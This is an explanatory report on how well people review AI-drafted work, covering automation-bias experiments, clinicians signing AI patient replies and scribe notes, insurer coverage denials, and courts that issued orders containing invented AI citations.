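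In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave people a good opportunity to correct AI drafts. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their own opinions on political proposals, then received AI versions, which they had to edit until the text reflected their views. They changed the AI paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, mostly in minor ways, and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time.

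Other people, who did not know the paragraphs' origin, rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did so. An engineer with doubts about a design could likewise sign an AI-drafted chapter that sounds more certain than the engineer is.

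Light editing may reflect a good draft rather than a careless editor. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid researchers to edit scientific abstracts. When the editors didn't know where an abstract came from, they changed AI-written ones less than human-written ones and found them easier to read. Reviewers accepted both kinds at similar rates. When the editors knew the source, the difference in editing disappeared, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts.

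In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both doctors and members of the public deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgment. This is a reason to work out an answer before opening the draft. But the writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had already written their own paragraphs, and most still approved the AI version unchanged. Forming a view first may be a better safeguard for calculated figures than for wording.

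### When errors become rare

As drafting tools improve, reviewers will see fewer errors, which may make them worse at finding the ones that remain. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items when they search images. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues found the same in newly trained airport screeners.

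*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people sorting images of white blood cells, explains that people become more inclined to answer "no" when abnormal cells are rare. People who work on the same material get used to the same low rate, so they can miss the same errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research on vigilance and notes that detection also declines the longer someone watches for a rare signal.

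Suppose a better tool reduces the errors in a chapter from 10 to 2. An engineer who used to find 90 per cent of the errors missed 1. If the engineer finds fewer than half of the errors in the new draft, more than 1 will remain on average. The table shows the break-even point for different starting rates.

| Share found in the old draft | Survivors out of 10 | Share the engineer must find in the new draft to do as well |
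|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 2 | 0% |
| 70% | 3 | 0% (at most 2 can survive) |

The new draft has a fifth as many errors, so more will remain after review only if the share that the engineer misses grows more than fivefold. An engineer who missed at least 20 per cent of the old draft's 10 errors can't miss more now, since the new draft contains only 2. Better drafts will therefore usually leave fewer errors in the signed document, except at an agency whose reviewers used to catch nearly everything.

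The total number of errors that survive review can fall while the number of serious ones rises. Suppose the old draft had 8 misspelt numbers and 2 conceptual errors, which are more serious. If the engineer caught 82 per cent of the misspelt numbers and 31 per cent of the conceptual errors, the rates in the study by Beck and colleagues, about 1.4 of each kind would survive on average, or 2.8 in all. Now suppose the new tool makes only the 2 conceptual errors. The engineer's overall detection rate falls from 72 to 31 per cent without any loss of attention, and 1.4 errors survive. If the engineer also becomes less watchful and catches only 15 per cent of the conceptual errors, 1.7 survive, which is fewer than the original 2.8 errors but more than the original 1.4 conceptual ones.

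The low-prevalence effect also suggests that the experiments on wrong advice overstate how well people catch errors in drafts that are mostly right. Errors were very common in those experiments, which gave people reason to stay alert. Half the recommendations that one group of doctors could consult were flawed, and in the emissions study the AI was wrong on four of the seven tables that counted. However, the evidence for the effect comes from tasks where people search images, which is different from reading an argument, so the size of the effect in permit review is unknown.

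### Expertise, training, warnings and time

Experience seems to help, though not enough to remove the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for inexperienced readers and 46 per cent for very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced training in radiology was also strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 trainee doctors took part.

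These results count against Zerilli and colleagues' conclusion that experts are as vulnerable as novices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also counts against it. It found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts do tasks from their own field, whereas most of the nine had online workers judge things they knew little about. But expertise is narrow, so a specialist in reactor fuel who also has to sign off on the wind loads may be little better than a novice at judging them.

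In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still misled doctors after 20 hours of training in AI. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all the doctors had it.

Warnings have helped in some experiments and failed in others. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of tissue by which of two colours was more common, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 students, telling people that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time made them follow fewer bad suggestions than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning also helped in the second experiment. But in the third, people with AI support still made more errors than those without it, even though the task was simple enough to do well alone.

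Zerilli and colleagues also report that warnings about the low accuracy of risk scores may have helped judges in simulated trials. Röttger and colleagues showed some writers a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but it didn't change how often they edited the text or which version they preferred. The Cornell Tech researchers warned people about the AI's bias before or after they wrote, and that didn't help either. A warning may work best when the reader has something definite to check, such as the colour of a cell or a figure in a test report. Even then the evidence is mixed, as Vicente and Matute acknowledge, citing Parasuraman and Manzey among others.

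In the emissions study, a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Being answerable for a reactor is a much stronger incentive, so this result is weak evidence about accountability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Workers in the emissions study who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

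The evidence on time pressure is inconsistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide. In their own experiment, they controlled for other differences and found that workers who took longer were more accurate, but these workers may have been more careful to begin with. An agency that shortens its reviews therefore can't predict from these studies how many more errors its staff will accept.

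### Minutes on a task and months on a file

Participants in the emissions study spent less than a minute on each table, and the doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes per case. An NRC reviewer may work on one application for many months, with time to repeat a calculation, ask a colleague or send the applicant a question. Any of these could expose an error that the reviewer missed on first reading. Experiments that end when the participant clicks "correct" can't measure how often such later checks catch errors.

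Long exposure to AI drafts could also make reviewers worse at catching errors. In earlier work by Vicente and Matute, people who had used a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors after they stopped using it. A reviewer who reads AI drafts every day might gradually come to judge what a complete chapter looks like from those drafts, and would then be less likely to notice a topic that they always leave out. The security analysts worked with their assistant for months, but each alert was a separate, fairly small job.

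People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. The Colorado officials wrote better questions during the trial than officials had sent in the original cases, even in the weeks without AI. Reviewers preferred the trial versions 56 per cent of the time and the originals 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been more skilled than average, that they had no backlog of cases, or that taking part made them more careful. An agency that tested its engineers in a similar trial could overestimate how well they would review drafts under an 18-month deadline.

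The errors in a long file are also connected. A wrong assumption about pressure on page 12 can feed into a dozen later calculations, which then agree with one another. A reviewer who catches the assumption may be able to correct them all, but if the reviewer accepts it, every later check will seem to confirm it. The experiments with planted errors did not test this kind of mistake, because each case, table or image stood alone.

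## What happens when clinicians sign what an AI drafted?

Medicine has the most evidence about people who sign AI drafts in their ordinary work. Doctors and nurses use AI to draft replies to patients and visit notes, and insurers use it to help decide which treatments to pay for. Only the insurers' decisions are strictly determinations, but the replies and notes are also signed by a clinician and can cause harm if they are wrong.

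Clinicians who sign AI drafts differ in how much they know apart from the draft. A doctor who signs a visit note was in the room. A doctor who answers a message may know the patient and can open the medical record. An insurer's doctor, like most permit reviewers, has only the file.

### Replies to patients' messages

More than 100 American health systems use AI to help answer messages that patients send their doctors through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI drafts and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35 to 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed the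 errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Two of the faulty drafts failed to recognise an emergency. One overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five doctors caught the error. The remaining errors were outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and a misspelt drug name. Most doctors missed the misspelt name, which is surprising because most online workers in the emissions study caught misspelt numbers. Proofreading errors may be hard for experts to catch when they read quickly.

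All the doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the same emergencies when writing their own replies. They also knew that no real patient would be hurt. But the test was closer to real work in one respect than the experiments in which half the advice was wrong, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. The researchers suggest that seeing mostly sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful, and 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI.

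Drafts can also change what doctors tell patients. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists in Boston answered questions from invented patients, then edited GPT-4's answers to such questions until they were fit to send. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were much closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the doctors' own replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more explanation and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in.

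Agreement between two doctors answering the same question also rose, from 0.10 without drafts to 0.52 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen, Guevara and colleagues see this consistency as a possible benefit, and it is one when the draft is right. But in 11 of the 156 ratings they gave the 100 drafts (two doctors rated 56 of them), the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the draft was sent unedited, and in one a risk of death, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the problem was. Two doctors who take their view of the urgency from the same wrong draft will make the same mistake, as may two engineers who review the same chapter.

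In real clinics, the main protection so far has been that clinicians ignore most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists pilots in which clinicians used 12 to 20 per cent of them. One of these pilots found no change in the time spent on messages, although clinicians reported less exhaustion. In another study, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in the drafts can give doctors more editing to do.

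This protection will probably weaken as the drafts get better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the record-keeping company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these drafts would need much less editing. The study did not establish that they were safe. If clinicians start sending most drafts with few changes, patients' safety will depend on how well clinicians catch the rare errors that remain.

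How clinicians edit a draft may also affect its accuracy. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took them less effort than editing the text themselves, but the revisions introduced errors. An engineer who asks a drafting tool to "make the section on leakage more cautious" faces the same risk, because the tool may alter a sentence that the engineer has already checked.

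### An AI check on the replies

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues at Stanford tested an AI checker for these drafts in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025). They gave it the patient's message, the draft and some data from the medical record, and compared its findings with those of a physician who had reviewed 100 drafts and found 102 errors. The checker found 30 of those errors, and 59 when it also received up to five earlier replies by clinicians to similar messages.

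The earlier replies helped because they showed the checker how that department handles such questions. This fits with the VeriHarness study, in which a model checked its own work better when it had procedures and materials it had not used in drafting. The NRC's plan to check applications against old questions uses a similar idea. However, the improved checker still missed 43 errors, and 75 of its 134 flags did not match anything the physician had marked. The count is strict, since a flag had to name the same specific error to match, but it suggests that doctors would have to read many false alarms.

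The checker was weakest on breaches of local working practice, much of which nobody had written down. It flagged problems with style and clarity more often than the physician did, and problems with clinical reasoning less often. A permit checker could have the same weakness if the agency's experienced staff know much of its practice but haven't written it down.

The archive of earlier replies may become less useful over time. It dates from a period when clinicians already had AI drafts, and they used 132 of the 1,570 drafts in the main sample. As they use more, the archive will contain more edited AI text, so the checker will increasingly compare new AI drafts with older ones. An agency whose checker learned from past safety evaluations would need to know which of them an AI had drafted.

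The Stanford team also used the checker to compare the drafts that clinicians used with those they discarded. Used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and discarded ones 0.69, so clinicians seemed to reject many bad drafts. Wrong names and incomplete answers were less common in the used drafts, but failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care were slightly more common. That increase is only about one percentage point and could reflect just one or two messages, but it matches the researchers' expectation that clinicians would reject drafts with obvious faults and miss subtle omissions.

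The researchers did all of this on stored messages and did not test whether doctors who saw the flags sent safer replies. They also do not report which model the checker ran on, so readers cannot tell from the study whether it shared the drafter's weaknesses.

### Notes of visits

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then edits and approves. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. DAX made no clear difference to time. Burnout scores were about 7 per cent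 better with either scribe than without one. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect on the notes the scribes drafted may be larger.

A randomised trial in which 66 practitioners started using an AI scribe in three waves found that it saved them about 22 minutes a day and reduced exhaustion, with no loss of note quality. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives these results, and UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes the design. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians try two products in turn. Burnout scores fell with both, but work on records outside scheduled hours hardly changed. That trial had no group without a scribe, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

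The savings were also modest in a study that followed five hospitals for more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a 10 per cent cut in documentation time and about half an extra visit a week. On burnout, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled several studies, describes the evidence as limited and finds that a new study could plausibly show no benefit.

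I would expect a less exhausted doctor to read more carefully.

But a doctor may also feel less exhausted because reading a draft takes less thought than writing a note, and the trials can't separate these explanations. Doctors in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported "occasional" clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, but these reports cover only the errors they noticed.

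### How many errors the notes contain

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to rate AI-drafted notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18 per cent left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5 per cent contained made-up information. The doctors judged that 19 drafts, or 5.3 per cent, had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 notes drafted in the pilot had an error this serious.

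The doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of the drafts untouched. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no fault worth recording, so these figures are consistent with doctors correcting nearly every error or missing many. The study rated the drafts but not the signed notes, so it can't show which happened. The average share of words changed ranged from 2 per cent for one doctor to 69 per cent for another.

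Ontario's auditor general also found errors in tests of 20 scribes for a provincial purchasing scheme. Nine invented clinical information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. These figures count scribes that failed at least once, so they can't be compared with the share of faulty notes at Davis.

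The tests may also be out of date. The consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that they covered scribes from 2024, while the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Falk added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the note. He is right, but this makes the clinician's review the main safeguard, and the trials measured how long the review took more closely than how well it worked.

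### Why it helps to have been there

A visit note is unusually easy to check because the doctor was there. If the draft leaves out the patient's weight loss, the doctor may remember it without opening a file, and that memory is evidence the scribe did not produce. At Davis, the doctors typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, when they could still remember much of it.

The review *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Clinicians checking these notes can compare them with what they remember of the case. But a permit reviewer was not present when the applicant tested a valve, so they cannot remember a failed test that the chapter leaves out. Good results with scribes are therefore weak evidence that a permit reviewer would catch as much.

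Being in the room helps less if the doctor doesn't understand the patient's language. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two vendors' scribes on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other 12. Of the 10 errors that affected the patient's own words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other all 10. A doctor who relied on the interpreter and used the second scribe to check the first would have seen matching notes on 8 of those errors.

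This finding applies to permits better than the error rates do, because AI systems from different companies can also repeat a wrong pressure value from an applicant's test report. The reviewer needs evidence recorded before the mistake, such as the instrument's original readings.

A second AI could check a scribe's note against the recording of the visit. This should be easier than checking a safety chapter, because the recording is short and contains almost everything that was said. None of the trials above reports testing this. The check would still miss anything the doctor saw but did not say aloud, and it would repeat the interpreter's errors if it relied on the interpreter's words.

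### Signing denials in bulk

Insurers' doctors were signing computer-generated decisions before language models were in use. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a program at the American insurer Cigna. It checked the code for a procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds to pay for it. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial as part of a batch, generally without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

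Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple matching tool, not AI, and that it did not stop anyone from receiving care because it was used after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. The case matters here because a qualified person signed each denial, but the signature showed almost nothing about whether that person had considered the claim.

In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a patients' class action over PxDx go ahead. In Minnesota, another judge let a claim proceed that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts by relying on an algorithm called nH Predict, although its policy documents said clinical staff would make the decisions. Neither ruling established that the insurer had done wrong, but they suggest that an organisation that promises a decision by a qualified person may have to show that the person actually made it.

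California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers must review how well their AI tools perform and open the tools to inspection. The law requires more than a signature, but it sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need logs of what the reviewer opened to tell whether they really considered the case.

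### Medicare's experiment with AI review

The largest public test of AI in coverage decisions is now WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. It runs in six states from January 2026 to December 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Patients in those states need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and private companies use AI to help review the requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that a human clinician must review every denial.

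The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, but they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests, and 10 patients appeal and win. It loses its payment for those 10 but may keep it for the other 90. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS does not believe this encourages denials, because CMS monitors denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot. CMS's argument depends on how many wrongful denials the monitoring finds.

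CMS found problems quickly. Between January and March, it sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, Hanson reports. If the companies followed the rules, a clinician had reviewed each of those denials. Patterns are visible only to someone who compares many decisions, so audits like these can catch problems that case-by-case review misses. A permitting agency could also regularly compare a sample of its AI-assisted approvals, although it would have far fewer approvals to draw from.

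The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes much of this use of AI. The group had released about 1,000 pages of other records in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says those records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) gives figures of 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while officials argued that advance approval can reduce fraud and control costs.

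None of this shows how many denials were wrong, since some of the denied requests may not have met Medicare's rules. To find out, CMS could have clinicians decide a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation. Little is known about the AI systems, as EFF points out, so outsiders can't judge whether the human reviewers are correcting the AI or following it.

### AI on both sides of a request

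Clinics also use language models to write requests for approval and appeals against denials, and start-ups offer to write appeals for patients. Private insurers in Medicare Advantage already use AI to process requests, according to *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. An AI can therefore write the visit note, turn it into a request and help decide whether to grant it.

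Suppose an insurer pays for a back injection only if the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The patient mentions six weeks of it during the visit, but the AI scribe leaves it out and the doctor doesn't notice. The clinic's AI writes a request from the note, and the insurer's AI correctly reports that the file contains no evidence of physiotherapy. A clinician who reads the whole file would reach the same conclusion. Changing the insurer's model wouldn't help, because the error is in the record they all used.

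In this example, the patient knows about the physiotherapy and has a reason to appeal, which makes coverage decisions easier to correct than many permits. SB 1120 and WISeR focus human review on denials because those are the decisions most likely to hurt a patient. In reactor licensing, a wrongful approval is the greater danger. The company would quickly contest a wrongful refusal, but it has little reason to challenge an approval granted despite a missing test, and people living near the plant may not know that the test is missing. If an agency copied the medical rule and required human review only for refusals, no one would have to examine the approvals, which need it most.

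## What happens when lawyers and judges work from AI drafts?

A court order in a Georgia divorce included two invented court cases, even though a lawsuit has several readers who should catch such errors. Many patients never appeal a wrongful denial, but a lawsuit usually has an opponent from the start, often with a lawyer whose job is to find fault with the other side's documents. A judge reads what both sides file, and an appeal court can review what the judge signs.

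### How invented cases got into a court order

*Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia Court of Appeals opinion (Watkins, 2025), describes a divorce case in which a lawyer cited seven cases that appear not to exist. The husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and served the papers "by publication", meaning he published a notice instead of having someone hand them to his wife. The trial court granted the divorce in July. The wife had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited the seven cases in a response to her request.

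The trial court denied the wife's request after a hearing. American trial judges often ask the winning side to prepare an order for them to sign, and Lynch appears to have drafted this one. The order relied on two of her seven invented cases.

The wife pointed this out when she appealed. Lynch ignored the point in responding to the appeal and cited 15 cases, of which seven did not exist and four were real but irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees that Georgia law does not allow on appeal. The Court of Appeals fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

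The appeal judges did not determine who or what had put the cases into the order, and they could only speculate that AI had written the brief. The case is still good evidence about review, because the husband's lawyer, the wife's side and the judge all had reason to look up the two citations before the order took effect, and nothing in the opinion suggests that any of them did.

The order could also have survived the appeal. Nobody had supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. The wife overcame that presumption by showing that the cases did not exist. She would probably have had a harder time if the order had misread two real cases instead.

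Eleven days after the ruling, a judge in Fulton County, Georgia, responded to the wider problem by requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify their citations, in proposed orders as well as in briefs (Schwall, 2025, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*). An order with the same title (Emadi, 2026) adopted similar rules in the same court a year later. Including proposed orders is sensible, but the certificate comes from the side that wrote the draft, so it doesn't add another reader.

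### Judges signed other people's drafts before AI

The leading American case on this practice is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. Phyllis Anderson had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programme and sued for sex discrimination when a man got the job. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city objected at length, and the judge then issued findings that differed considerably from the draft. An appeal court still viewed them with suspicion because they had begun as the winning lawyer's draft, and it reversed the decision.

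The Supreme Court shared some of this suspicion but ruled for Anderson. It criticised judges who copy the winner's findings word for word, especially when the findings are conclusions that cite no evidence. It also recognised that lawyers who know they have won may be tempted to exaggerate. But it held that findings a judge adopts, even word for word, are the judge's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are "clearly erroneous".

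It helped that the trial judge had decided the case before seeing the draft and had let the city object to it. A judge who uses AI could do both. But the parties don't normally see drafts by a judge's own staff, so they can't object to an AI draft until the judge has issued it. The parties also know which way a draft by the winning lawyer will lean, whereas an AI draft may lean in a direction nobody expects.

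The "clearly erroneous" rule covers findings of fact. Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, so they can correct a misread precedent without deferring to the trial judge. If an AI draft misstates the evidence and the judge signs it, that mistake may be harder to correct on appeal than a legal one.

### Two federal judges explain their orders

In October 2025, two federal judges, one in Mississippi (Wingate, 2025) and one in New Jersey (Neals, 2025), answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley about faulty decisions that their staff had prepared with AI.

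| | Judge Wingate | Judge Neals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Temporary restraining order, 20 July 2025 | Opinion in a securities case, 30 June 2025 |
| Use of AI | A law clerk drafted with Perplexity, an AI search tool | A law school intern did research with ChatGPT, against the judge's policy |
| What went wrong in review | Staff published an early draft that had skipped the usual review, including the citation check | The same |
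| Who raised the errors | The defendants | The defendants' lawyers, three weeks later |
| Main change | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of the cited cases | A written ban on AI for research and drafting, and a stricter review process |

Neither draft went through the review, so these cases don't show whether it would have caught the errors. Neither judge said in their letter whether they had read the draft before the court issued it as a decision.

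The changes only partly address the errors. Neals's intern had already broken a spoken ban and the law school's rules, so putting the ban in writing may not stop the next intern. Wingate's printouts should expose invented cases and make misread ones easier to spot. But according to MeriTalk, his order named people who were not parties, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. To catch those errors, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file and the statute.

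Wingate's court at first called the mistakes "clerical". He later said that staff had failed to confirm some information, and that the core legal reasoning and the outcome were sound. That may be right, but a restraining order depends heavily on its facts, so the reasoning and outcome are hard to separate from them.

Both judges also mention that the tool they use to check citations now includes AI and that their clerks verify its results. A court that bans AI drafting may therefore still use AI for checking. Neither judge gives an error rate for the tool or names the model it uses.

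According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the federal courts' interim guidance of 31 July 2025 allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose this. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors thought Neals had overreacted and that courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. They have a point, since the failure in both cases was publishing an unreviewed draft, and a human draft can contain serious errors too.

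A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority in a ruling, if the fabrication is material. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, notes that the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions, and that using AI would not in itself be misconduct.

### What the count of known cases can show

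Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered".

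The latest figures will probably rise as more decisions are found. The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The current total minus the 2026 cases is 944, so roughly 230 older decisions were added later. A similar delay could explain much of the drop between the second and third quarters.

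Lawyers' growing use of AI is some reason to think the decline is real. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers estimated that the share of lawyers' complaints showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5 per cent in 2024 to about a third in 2026. If AI use is growing this fast while fabrications stay level or fall, the number of fabrications per AI-assisted document must be falling. But complaints cite few cases, and the study covers only one county.

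Better models may not be the whole explanation. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Lawyers may now be using tools that look up cases, or checking citations more carefully after seeing colleagues fined.

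The database can't show how many errors go unnoticed. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on made-up material. The count therefore misses false statements that both the opponent and the judge accept, as well as those a lawyer quietly corrects. If the count falls, AI could be making fewer mistakes, or its remaining mistakes could be harder to notice. The database also covers the United States better than other countries because US court records are easier to get.

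Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the known cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Lawyers may also hide the cause of an error. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court that false quotations came from a draft he had filed by mistake. He did not mention that he had used AI, and the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

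### Real cases that don't support the point

Invented cases are easy to detect because databases of real cases exist independently of the AI. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers developers a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. A program can do this in moments without understanding the argument.

Even this check can fail. One of Lynch's invented cases, *Miller v. Miller*, had two citations. One leads to a real Georgia decision involving someone called Miller, but it is a criminal appeal with no connection to divorce. A program that checked only whether the citation existed would have passed it.

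A slanted account of a real case is much harder to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that the case will appear in a citation service, and a quick skim may show that it concerns a related area of law. To catch the error, someone has to read the decision and compare it with the sentence that cites it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a supportive passage must also come from the right jurisdiction, still be good law, and apply at that stage of a case. Checking all this means redoing part of the drafter's legal reasoning.

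Looking up all 15 cases cited in a brief might take a few minutes. If each decision takes 20 minutes to read, checking what the decisions support takes five hours.

Hicks matches the main kinds of error with what catches them. The table adds invented quotations and some examples.

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | The two cases in the Georgia order | A search of a case database |
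| Invented quotation from a real case | A sentence in quotation marks that the court never wrote | A text search of the decision |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | The four irrelevant cases in Lynch's brief | Reading the decision |
| Real case that is no longer good law | A decision that a higher court has overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case |
| Weak argument | A concession that the client didn't need to make | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

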